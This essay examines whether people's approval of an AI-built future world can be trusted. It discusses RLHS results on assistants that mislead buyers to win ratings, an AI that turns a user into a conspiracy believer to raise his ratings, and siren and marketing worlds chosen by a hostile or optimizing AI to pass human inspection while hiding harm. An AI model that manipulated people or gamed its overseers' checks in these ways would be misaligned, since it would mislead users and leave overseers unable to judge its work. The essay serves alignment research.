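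How an AI organises what it knows may also matter. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues lost little accuracy when they shortened interviews to summaries, but digital twins built from a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than those given the full record. The paper sorts a person's answers into three profiles: who she is and what she knows, how she makes decisions, and what she prefers. Coherent extrapolated volition requires a similar separation, and real survey answers would be as hard to sort as the nurse's reasons for working nights.

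### Judging after the consequences

One remedy for poor forecasting is to show people the consequences before asking what they think. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea. Developers commonly train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the assistant's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. But people often rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so they have to predict the outcome, and the assistant can influence that prediction. For example, an assistant can earn a high rating by making a bad television sound wonderful.

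The alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, changes when the rating comes:

1. A user talks to the assistant and decides what to do, for example which television to buy.
2. A separate model of the world simulates what follows, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and then rates the assistant.

The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant's sales talk can't affect it. The researchers can ensure this by keeping the conversation out of the world model's instructions, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

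During training, another language model played the users and the evaluators. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by how well it served the user. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable option was available for $800 scored 0.8. As ordinary RLHF training went on, the simulated users became more satisfied while their scores fell below zero. In training with hindsight, satisfaction and scores rose together.

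The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half talked to an assistant trained in the ordinary way, and half to one trained with hindsight. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

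| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so people could not tell from the conversation which assistant was misleading them. The difference was large once they saw the outcome. This supports the test-run argument's claim that experience corrects judgments distorted by information from an interested party. It also gives some support to the simpler view, since simulated outcomes were enough to train the better assistant and nobody had to live through a bad purchase.

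But the outcome was a plain fact about a television, and the researchers had told participants what to want, so nobody could discover after two years that she no longer cared about resolution or would have been happier with a radio. The nurse would have to learn the facts about a new world and also find out what she thought of them. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more adaptable simulation. The method also relies on an outcome that the assistant can't influence, but a superintelligent AI could influence the outcome if it both recommended a world and simulated how it would turn out.

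### Forecasting a life nobody has led

None of these studies tests the main case, in which people judge a world unlike any in the data after living there for years. The tenure and dialysis studies come closest in the length of time they cover, but the professors and patients lived among people whose lives had not changed, and others had been through the same thing before them. The AI studies mostly use ordinary questions about present-day life, a subject covered extensively in language models' training data. Good results on these questions show that an AI can fill in a person's missing answers, but they are much weaker evidence that it can predict how she would react to conditions no one has written about from experience.

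Researchers could run a better test without building a new world. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses the earlier answers of 6,276 members of a Dutch survey panel to predict what the same people said in 2023 and 2024. The same design could be applied to people whose lives changed completely between surveys, such as those who emigrated or joined a monastery. For example, researchers could have an AI predict whether each of a thousand people about to emigrate to one country will be glad of it in five years, and seal the predictions so that they don't influence anyone. To imitate a world nobody has lived in yet, they would also have to exclude everything written by earlier emigrants to that country from the AI's training data.

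Suppose six hundred of the thousand emigrants turn out to be glad, and 90 per cent give the same verdict again a month later. Predicting "glad" for everyone would be right 60 per cent of the time. If the AI were right 85 per cent of the time, people who think a verdict has to be lived would have to concede that the verdicts were largely predictable before anyone left. A result near 60 per cent would count against the simpler view, particularly if larger models and fuller life histories brought no improvement, because the emigrants' verdicts would then be stable once reached but not predictable beforehand. One such failure would not refute a claim about superintelligent AI, but a long series of them would make it harder to believe.

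Supporters of the formation view need a different result, since they expect people's verdict to depend on the route they took. Some governments assign newcomers to towns, and researchers could study a case where the choice was random. They would have to let members of both groups live in both towns, because if people in one town were happier, the town might just be nicer. If each group still preferred the town it had started in, years later and after hearing the other group's reasons, the random assignment would have shaped what they wanted. If the two groups came to agree, that would be evidence that they had discovered a preference they already had.

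A single success with emigrants also wouldn't show that the AI could predict reactions to a much less familiar life, because emigrants still work, age and bury their parents. Repeating the test with increasingly unfamiliar lives would help show whether its accuracy falls. Suppose the AI was right about 85 per cent of emigrants, 75 per cent of people entering monasteries and 62 per cent of people wintering alone in Antarctica. It would then be a poor guide to life without ageing, unless somebody could explain why its accuracy had fallen and why it should recover.

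## Whether approval from inside a world shows that it is good

With a perfect forecast, people could know now that the nurse will approve of a new world after five years in it, but they would still have to decide how much her approval proves. A safe trial would leave them with the same problem. Suppose a thousand people live in the new world, nobody is harmed, and at the end all of them want to keep it. They might have come to like some other world just as much if they had lived there instead.

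### The philosopher and the fiddler

Bykvist pairs his marriage example with a more cheerful one, in which a philosopher can either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. She will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. In the table below, a positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she is against it, and 0 means she is neutral. The numbers in the last two rows are Bykvist's, for a case of this kind, and the row for her view before choosing is invented.

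| Where she is when she judges | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 6 | 1 |
| In Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| In Sweden | 6 | 8 |

Whichever life she tried, she would report after a few years that she preferred it to the other. So her approval of Sweden can't by itself show that she was right to go there.

More information might not settle the matter. Some wants are conditional on the person continuing to have them. A man may want to be married only if he would still want it once married, and he will drop the idea if he learns that he wouldn't. Bykvist points out that ideals are different. Someone who wants to be honest usually wants this even for a future in which he has stopped caring about honesty. The philosopher and the fiddler could both know all the facts and still disagree because their ideals differ.

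Telling her to follow her actual preferences doesn't help either, because Oxford would be better for her if she went to Oxford, and Sweden would be better if she went to Sweden. She would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what to do.

Bykvist's own answer is to compare how much she would favour each life while leading it. She would be neutral about Oxford (0) and would love Sweden (8), so Sweden is better for her. He ignores the −2 and the 6 because he thinks how someone would feel about a life she never leads has no bearing on how good that life is. The comparison doesn't require precise measurement here, since it is easy to tell indifference from love.

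Under this rule, people need to know both how much the nurse approves of a new world and how much she would have favoured her old life if she had stayed in it.

The rule also shows why the wording of the question matters. Suppose the fiddler gave Oxford an 8 and Sweden a 6. She would then prefer Oxford wherever she lived, although she would be neutral about her life in Oxford and like her life in Sweden. In Sweden, she would say yes if asked whether she liked her life, and also yes if asked whether she would rather have had the Oxford life. Bykvist thinks Sweden is still better for her, while economists who care only about comparisons would choose Oxford. If researchers running a trial asked the nurse only one of these questions, they could record her as a supporter or an opponent of the same world, depending on which one they asked.

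This rule, like any based on later approval, seems to let an AI succeed by altering the nurse until she loves whatever it has built. Bykvist avoids this problem by assuming that every attitude in his tables is rational, autonomous and authentic. In a real trial, people would have to find out which attitudes met those conditions.

### Adding up the selves

Bykvist has no row for the time before the choice, because he assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew (2019) thinks someone facing such a choice should maximise a weighted sum of the values of her past, present and future selves, so his proposal gives some weight to her values before the choice.

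Leave her past aside for the moment. Let her present self have weight *w* and the future self who would lead the life have weight 1 − *w*. The table then gives:

- Oxford: 6*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 6*w*
- Sweden: 1*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 7*w*

Oxford wins if *w* is more than 8/13, or about 0.62. With equal weights, Sweden wins by 4.5 to 3.

Her past preferences can change the result. Suppose that as a student she dreamed of Oxford and would have given it 9 and Sweden 1. If her past self gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two selves get 0.4 each, Oxford scores 4.2 and Sweden 3.8.

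Approval from inside a world therefore counts on Pettigrew's view, but how much it counts depends on the weights. People usually care most about their present and near future and hardly consider what they wanted in the past. Counting every year equally, which might seem fairer, would give 300/350, or about 86 per cent, of the weight to the future of a fifty-year-old nurse who moves to a world without ageing and lives to 350. With equal weighting, people's objections to entering a new world would matter less the longer it kept them alive.

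Pettigrew recommends using evidence about how other people's preferences changed to estimate how one's own will change. If 95 per cent of new parents wished they were childless again, a person considering parenthood would estimate a 95 per cent chance of coming to wish the same. No such evidence exists for a future world before anyone has tried living in it, and after a trial the evidence comes from the people whose approval may not show that the world is good.

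According to the encyclopedia, Paul (2022) makes two objections. One is that Pettigrew, in his sum, treats a person's future selves like other people. A group choosing a restaurant can reasonably add up its members' wishes, but the philosopher is deciding who to become, and the fiddler does not yet have a claim on her.

A story by the philosopher Derek Parfit supports Paul. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit a fortune, and he fears that the money will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife to think of him as no longer existing if this happens. When he is older and rich he may be delighted with his life, but the young man would not accept that as evidence that things had gone well for him. Most people are less strict with their future selves, and the nurse might be happy to become someone who no longer wanted to work. It would be hard to justify using the same weights for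 her and the Russian.

Paul's other objection is that the sum requires a common scale for different selves. Suppose the fiddler uses bigger numbers than the philosopher, and her 6 and 8 should be 3 and 4. She still prefers Sweden and would make the same choices, but with equal weights Sweden now loses to Oxford, 2.5 to 3. Pettigrew has suggested a way to match the scales, but whether any such method works is still an open question.

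### Learning to like it and giving up on the rest

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used it in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that change to fit what a person can get. In his account the change is unintentional, so someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy cheap food because she is short of money is not an example.

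Suppose that after five years the nurse says she no longer misses the ward. She may have learned that what she loved about it was working closely with a few people, which she now does in a choir. Or she may have given up, and her wish to go back faded because the wards are closed and wishing for them hurt. She would say the same words in both cases and might be equally cheerful.

Giving up a desire can be sensible. A climber who loses the use of her legs will probably be happier if she stops longing for mountains. But her contentment is not evidence that the accident was good for her, or a good reason for anyone else to want the same injury. Similarly, the nurse's contentment might be a good reason to leave her where she is without being a reason to send other people there.

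In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review several ways people's wants come to fit their circumstances. After choosing between two things, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand. They also persist longer with a failing project if they have already put a lot into it. Both effects could apply to someone who has given five years to a new world, since they made a difficult choice without a settled view and have invested heavily in it. Kanwal and Tran also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and obedience. Members of a badly treated group in the new world might approve of it because they had learned not to expect better.

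Elster noticed that what a person has learned should mostly stay with her when her old options return, while a desire she lost because her options narrowed should come back. The trial could help separate the two explanations by opening a ward with real patients and offering the nurse her job. If she visits, remembers the work fondly and goes back to the choir, she has probably learned something about herself. If she soon takes the job, her earlier indifference was probably resignation. The test is imperfect, because she might have forgotten how to nurse or be afraid of losing her new friends.

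### Would people leave a simulation they already live in?

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank and believe that the experiences were real. He asked whether she should plug in. Most people refuse, and many philosophers concluded from this that people value contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives refusal rates of 84 per cent in one study and 71 per cent in another.

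De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. They could unplug, or stay and forget the conversation. The students were in three groups of 24. One group heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, another heard that they were really rich artists in Monaco, and the third heard nothing about their real lives.

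In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove the advantage of familiarity altogether. Participants advised a stranger called Boris on whether to choose the machine or reality for good. Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in each and had enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the question but made Boris equally happy in both. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, then tested how much other people matter.

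| Situation | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Entering Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside; prison outside | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside; wealth in Monaco outside | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |
| Entering a personal machine | 140 | 42% |
| The same, after all family and friends have entered machines of their own | 101 | 68% |

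Half of the Monaco group would have kept a simulated student life rather than move to a real and luxurious one. De Brigard concludes that people are attached to the life they have had, real or virtual, and that this also explains why they refuse Nozick's machine. He makes the same case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). If he is right, people who had spent five years in a trial world would have a reason to approve of it unrelated to its quality, because it would be the life they had.

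But attachment to the familiar is probably not the whole explanation. Rowland points out that De Brigard's scenarios transfer the advantage of the familiar to the machine rather than removing it. When Boris could expect equal happiness either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him, which suggests that people care about reality but will give it up for enough pleasure. In Weijers's earlier experiments, acceptance of the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the one with Boris. Only 12 of those points came from removing the advantage of the familiar. The rest came from choosing for a stranger and from removing other distractions.

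Some of the attachment may also be to people, since unplugging would mean leaving everyone the students knew. In the last two rows of the table, the share who would enter a machine rises from 42 to 68 per cent once family and friends have gone, even though participants knew they would meet only simulated versions of them. These are small surveys about an imaginary choice, and many participants ignore the rules. In one study, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine did so for reasons the story ruled out, such as a fear that it would break down.

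A trial could estimate attachment by also questioning people who stayed at home. Suppose the inhabitants rate the new world 4 points above the old one, and comparable people outside rate the old world 1 point above the new. Let *g* be how much better the new world seems without attachment, and let *a* be the bonus that people give to wherever they live. Then

*g* + *a* = 4 and *g* − *a* = −1,

so *g* = 1.5 and *a* = 2.5. The new world still comes out ahead, but by much less than its inhabitants say. This assumes that both groups are equally attached to their homes and use the scale alike. It also counts attachment as an error, and that is debatable when the attachment is to a friend. The friends the nurse has made in the new world are a good reason for her to stay, though they are no reason for a stranger to join her.

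### When an AI changes the judge

In these cases, people change because they live somewhere new. In a world run by an AI, the AI could also change them, and it might have a motive to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. A reward function gives a number to each thing an AI might do, and training pushes the AI towards high totals. Designers usually treat a person's reward function as fixed, but the paper lets it depend on her state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

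Their example is Bob. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state he would rate being shown them at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and a believer rates them at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then showing him conspiracy theories at each of *n* steps scores

−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2).

The total is positive from three steps onwards, so an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it has at least three steps. Bob will approve from then on, and the AI does not have to lie to him about how he feels, because he really likes it.

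Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing judgements an AI should serve. Six of them are:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI accepts a short protest in exchange for lasting approval, as with Bob. |
| The person at the end | Any change is allowed if it wins her over. |
| The person at the start | The AI may freeze her wants or push her into a life she will hate. |
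| The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her to become wiser than that. |
| An ideal version of her, as in CEV | Somebody has to say which version is ideal. |
| Every self she could become | The AI may have to do nothing. |

The rule about the person at the start fails in another example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, even though it looks the safest. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he gets. Under the last rule in the table, the AI may act only if every self Bob could become rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The natural Bob objects, so the AI has to leave him alone. An AI under this rule could hardly build the nurse a new world if any self she might become would object.

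Suppose instead that Bob is a heavy drinker who hates the thought of giving up, and that the AI coaxes him into a treatment programme. He again rates the first week at −100 and every later week at +100, but many people would now be glad that the AI had stepped in. Carroll and colleagues accept that the right rule may sometimes depend on facts that the model leaves out. If so, even complete ratings from the inhabitants can't show whether an AI has educated or manipulated them.

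### Limits on how far a person may change

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, so designers should limit how they do it. In their proposal, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being under five conditions:

- It does not create too much conflict between her passing urges and her goals, commitments and values.
- When she looks back from the end, she endorses what happened.
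- Her preferences don't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Her factual beliefs, where they shape what she wants, don't become less accurate on average.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

The condition about looking back relies on the person's final preferences, which the AI may have produced. Serving the person as she is at the end has the same fault. Bob the believer would easily meet this condition, so the others have to rule him out. The condition about beliefs probably would, since conspiracy theories are mostly false. It would also rule out the nurse's approval if she liked leisure only because she wrongly believed that the sick were well cared for without her.

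Limiting how far the AI can move a person's values from a baseline gives less protection than it seems to, because even a small change can reverse her verdict. In the earlier model of the nurse's reflection, she endorsed a world without work if the weight she gave to free time settled above 0.5. If that weight would settle at 0.49 without the AI's influence but settles at 0.51 with it, she endorses the world only because of the AI. The limit is more useful against large changes, such as when a woman who lived for her patients can't remember, after a year, why she did.

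The right baseline is also unclear. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for teaching. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences come from discrimination or addiction. A new world has no obvious baseline, because people can't live in it and also be as they would have been without it. The proposal is a sketch and leaves open how to measure most of these quantities.

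### Signs that a verdict can be trusted

If no formula is enough, people could look for signs that an inhabitant's approval is sound. The signs below apply only if nobody is deceiving the inhabitants about their world, and such deception is a further danger.

The nurse might agree beforehand that friends may try to change her mind but that nobody may use drugs to do it. Her agreement would make the change more legitimate, but it would tell us little about whether the world is good, since people can consent to a change and end up liking something bad. It is also unclear when a person's earlier agreement should override what she wants later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she wants a burger and tells it to forget what she said. Always holding her to her earlier request would prevent her from learning that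 it was a mistake, but there would be little point in making the request if she could always cancel it.

Someone judging a new life should also remember the old one. A person in Nozick's machine has forgotten entering it, so she is satisfied without comparing the two lives. Before she leaves, the nurse could write in a diary what she loves about the ward and would be sorry to lose. Five years later, a friend who stayed behind could ask her to describe the ward and check her answer against the diary. If she remembers only bad backs and cold coffee, but the diary is full of patients she was fond of, her approval of the new life rests partly on a false picture of the old one. An accurate memory would not remove her attachment to her new life, but she would at least be weighing the right things.

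The right to leave helps more because it addresses resignation directly. Someone who could leave on any day but stays is less likely to have talked herself into liking the world because she had no alternative. But the right is useful only if the old world still exists, has a place for her, and includes people she loves. Weijers's 68 per cent suggests that once everyone else has moved to the new world, many people would follow whatever they thought of it, and they might stay for the same reason.

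A measure of approval also has to include the people who leave. Suppose a thousand people enter, 400 go home during the five years, and 570 of the remaining 600 approve. A survey of the remaining residents would show 95 per cent approval, but only 57 per cent of those who entered stayed and approved.

Agreement among people who arrived by different routes, such as newcomers assigned to different towns, would suggest that approval was not an accident of one person's history. But it is weak evidence if everyone meets the same influence on arrival. A drug in the water that made people love the place would make them all agree, however they arrived. So the comparison should include people whom the AI has had little chance to influence, and people who grew up in the new world and then spent several years in the old one. If those natives also prefer the new world after making a life in the old one,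 attachment to the familiar can't easily explain their preference.

### Why a no would prove more

Adaptation and attachment both push people towards approving of the world they live in. So when the inhabitants reject it anyway, their verdict deserves more weight than an approval would. Some invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose a new world is as likely as not to be one that the nurse would endorse on reflection. If it is, she says yes after five years with probability 0.95. If it isn't, she still says yes with probability 0.70, because she has got used to it. The chance that she would endorse the world on reflection is then:

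- after a yes: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58 per cent
- after a no: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 14 per cent

Her yes barely changes the probability that the world is good, while her no is strong evidence that it is bad. Now suppose that a good memory, a real way to leave and the other safeguards reduce the chance of a mistaken yes from 0.70 to 0.20. A yes then raises the probability that the world is good to 0.95/1.15, or about 83 per cent. The safeguards are valuable because they make her less likely to approve a bad world, but how much they would really achieve is unknown.

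A rejection is weaker evidence against a world when it comes from someone like Bykvist's bachelor, who will want whichever life he doesn't have. He would reject the new world after five years, but he would have rejected the old one too, so his answer reflects his temperament more than the quality of either world. People running a trial could allow for this by asking those who stayed at home whether they would rather be somewhere else. If those at home are just as discontented, the inhabitants' complaints may be ordinary restlessness.

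## Worlds designed to win approval

The discussion of approval so far has assumed that nobody is deceiving the inhabitants. But a superintelligent AI might choose a world because people would approve of it, rather than because it is good. A siren world passes human inspection while hiding something terrible. A marketing world is one that a search picks because it seems good to inspectors, whether or not it is. In both cases the approval comes from selection or design, unlike the approval of someone who gets used to a new home without being deceived.

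### A designer who knows the test

The argument about siren worlds starts with an evil AI that people have confined almost completely. It may only design future worlds, show them to people and supply a plan for building each one. If people approve of a world, the plan works exactly as described. The AI has to do all of this honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

People examine each world using their inspection criteria, including their values, the questions they think to ask, the statistics they request and every method they have for finding out what is really going on. However long the list of criteria is, it is far simpler than a world with billions of people in it. The AI can satisfy every criterion and still put any amount of suffering where the criteria don't detect it. A perfect list would prevent this, but people who had one would already know what makes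 a world good.

A world designed to win approval could seem strange and rather frightening at first, with a hint of something worth understanding. An inspector who follows the hint finds that the world confirms ideas about a good life that she had never managed to put into words. Whenever she has a doubt, a closer look resolves it. After a month she thinks she has learned a great deal about her own values, and she is unlikely to suspect that the AI planned what she would learn.

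### Bad worlds without a bad designer

If an AI could design siren worlds, a wide enough search will also find them, even if nobody means any harm. Suppose a computer generates possible worlds at random, scores them by the inspection criteria and keeps the one with the highest score. In this invented example, one world in a million is acceptable, meaning people would be glad to live there. One in a billion is a siren world, and siren worlds always score higher than acceptable ones. The chance that a search of *N* worlds includes at least one siren world is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ.

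| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren worlds expected | Chance of at least one siren world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A search of ten million worlds nearly always chooses an acceptable one. A search of ten billion finds a thousand times as many acceptable worlds, but it also finds about ten siren worlds and almost always chooses one of those.

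Having more good worlds than siren worlds doesn't help if the search keeps only the world with the highest score. It may well be easier to make people happy than to fake their happiness, because a siren world needs extra machinery to conceal its horrors. Good worlds would then be much more common, and in the example they outnumber siren worlds by a thousand to one.

A marketing world doesn't have to hide anything horrible. Two superintelligent AIs might compete for the highest score on a happiness scale that both of them know. One looks after happy people and leaves them free, so some of them grumble or are out for a walk when the observer visits. The other controls lifelike puppets that can display whatever the scale measures, so it will win. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Adding checks doesn't solve the problem, because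 if worlds have to pass a summary score, an automatic audit and a visit from inspectors, the search will select worlds that are good at passing all three.

### Stopping at good enough

One remedy is to take the first world that passes the test instead of looking for the best. In the example, acceptable worlds outnumber siren worlds by a thousand to one, so the first world to pass has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a siren world. Keeping the best of ten million raises that chance to about 1 per cent.

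This works only if the test is not too demanding, so insisting on an excellent world can be as dangerous as searching too widely. A harder test rejects many honest worlds but few siren worlds, because siren worlds are designed to pass. If only one world in a billion were honest and passed, the first world to pass would have a 50 per cent chance of being a siren world. If only one in ten billion were, that chance would rise to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

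People could also search fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly not include a siren world, but the chance of finding an acceptable one would be only about 0.1 per cent.

A better way to keep the search small is to consider only futures that people could reach through decisions they understand. Suppose they face 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which AI systems to switch on or which charities to support. These give 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations. People already think these decisions matter, so the resulting worlds are more likely to include an acceptable one than the same number of random worlds. Even if one in a billion were a siren world, the chance of finding any among them would be about 3 per cent. However, this works only if none of the decisions switches on an AI that tries to score well with the inspectors. If one did, half of the combinations, nearly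 17 million, would include an AI that produces marketing worlds.

### Whether narrowing the search helps

Critics accept that the highest-scoring world may not be the best, but they see no reason why it should be worse than a typical world that passes. If score and quality are unrelated among the worlds that pass, choosing the highest score is like choosing at random, so it does no harm. Because people wrote the criteria to track quality, the winner should, if anything, be slightly better than average. If it turns out badly, the critics blame the criteria rather than the breadth of the search.

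Supporters reply that narrowing the search is meant to reduce the chance that even one siren world is present to win, not the proportion of siren worlds. This is correct if siren worlds score higher than honest ones, but the critics' model omits that assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one siren world in a hundred could beat the best of the 10,000 acceptable worlds, a siren world would win the search of ten billion about one time in ten.

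High scores may also become misleading. Among ordinary worlds, seeming good and being good usually go together, since changes like ending a famine improve both. Among the highest-scoring worlds, real improvements are harder to find, but an inspector's blind spots are about as easy to exploit as before. The further the search goes, the more of its gains will probably come from the blind spots. Even so, the winner could be a decent world that makes an unusually good impression, rather than a terrible one. The critics' model fits worst when the designer is hostile, because such a designer deliberately combines a high score with low quality.

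### Living there instead of looking

Living in a world for five years is a much more thorough test than inspecting it. Residents notice things an inspector would never think to ask about, such as the fact that nobody over sixty seems to laugh. They are also more likely to encounter rare faults. Suppose each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering a particular fault on any given day. Over five years, a thousand residents will spend about 1.8 million days there and encounter the fault about 180 times. An inspector who samples a hundred of those days has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it.

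This assumes that the faults occur at random, but a hostile designer would hide them from the residents. The victims might live on another continent or exist only inside a computer. The harm might begin in the sixth year, after the verdict, or the residents might forget every bad night by morning. The residents would need instruments to discover such things, and the AI might have built those instruments.

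A designer would also learn from residents' complaints which faults to hide. Suppose two worlds start with 64 faults each, and every year the residents find and report half of the faults that are still visible. One designer repairs each reported fault, and the other conceals it. Residents of both worlds report 32 faults in the first year, then 16, 8, 4 and 2, so the records of complaints are identical. But after five years the first world has two faults left, and the second still has all 64.

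Trials have the advantage of being slow. Because each takes years, people could try perhaps ten worlds, and ten random worlds would almost never include a siren world. But defenders of the simpler view expect an AI to be able to predict people's verdicts. Such an AI could score ten billion worlds beforehand and offer people the ten most likely to please them. The trials would then be the last stage of a search through all ten billion. So the better an AI is at predicting approval, the less people learn by approving of a world it chose because it predicted they would.

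### The last judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considers a final check before an AI acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would "peek at the outcome and return one bit of information, 1 or 0". He expects the theory of safe AI to determine whether a judge is necessary, and he warns that it would be hard to set one up safely.

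The judge could stop the AI but not adjust what it does, because Yudkowsky thinks anyone who steered the outcome would be taking over the world. After a refusal, the programmers could start again from a different design. He would allow them about three tries, which amounts to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but he would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen. The limit is meant to keep programmers from looking for a future that suits them personally. It also protects against marketing worlds, because the programmers can search through only about three candidates.

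Yudkowsky writes at length about the danger that the judge would reject a good future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He is sure that something about a much better future would horrify people today, and he asks whether people in the past should have a veto. In one of his hard cases, an AI has followed the wishes of infants so literally that they never grow into ordinary human beings. The judge sees their grieving parents, reads learned philosophical arguments for the arrangement, and has to decide whether to switch the AI off.

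A siren world would not have this trouble, because its designer would leave out anything that might shock the judge. Suppose a good future has a 60 per cent chance of passing and a siren world has a 99 per cent chance. If the two were equally likely at first, the probability that a world is good after the judge says yes is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.99) ≈ 38 per cent.

The judge's approval would then be evidence against the world. The judge would be much more useful for catching an honest failure, such as an extrapolation error that produced a miserable world nobody had tried to make attractive. Coherent extrapolated volition does not aim to please the judge, so if it failed, it might well fail in this way. But if the AI had a hidden aim and tried to get past the judge, it would need to study only one person.

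### A judge with unlimited time

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaces the hurried judge with a hypothetical one, a simulated human with powerful resources and an extremely long time to think. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. In Christiano's version, the AI adopts whatever values the simulated human would finally choose. It would not have to run the simulation, because the description fixes the answer and the AI can reason about what that answer is. Christiano does not think this is an adequate way to control an AI, only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

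The idea of siren worlds grew out of this proposal. With enough computing power, the simulated person could search all possible worlds, far more than ten billion, for the best one. She would come across siren worlds during the search, and unlimited time would only prolong her exposure to them.

Defenders answer that she would know about this danger too. She could let one copy of herself examine a world while other copies, who never saw it, checked the first for suspicious changes. Critics reply that such precautions can't guarantee success, and that if we can describe from outside how the procedure might go wrong, we can't define what is good as whatever it produces. The critics seem right about the definition. As a method for finding out what is good, the procedure would probably be safer if she worked out general principles first and avoided inspecting finished worlds.

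### How far an AI can move people's judgement

Nobody can test people on a siren world, but researchers have measured how much an AI can change people's opinions in a short conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

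The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the control conversations did. The human persuaders did less well:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

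The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and length. Normally it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports similar evidence from earlier experiments that factual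 detail accounts for much of the persuasive effect. It also reports conflicting results on whether an AI gains much by tailoring its message to the individual, so a personal appeal for a siren world would not necessarily be irresistible.

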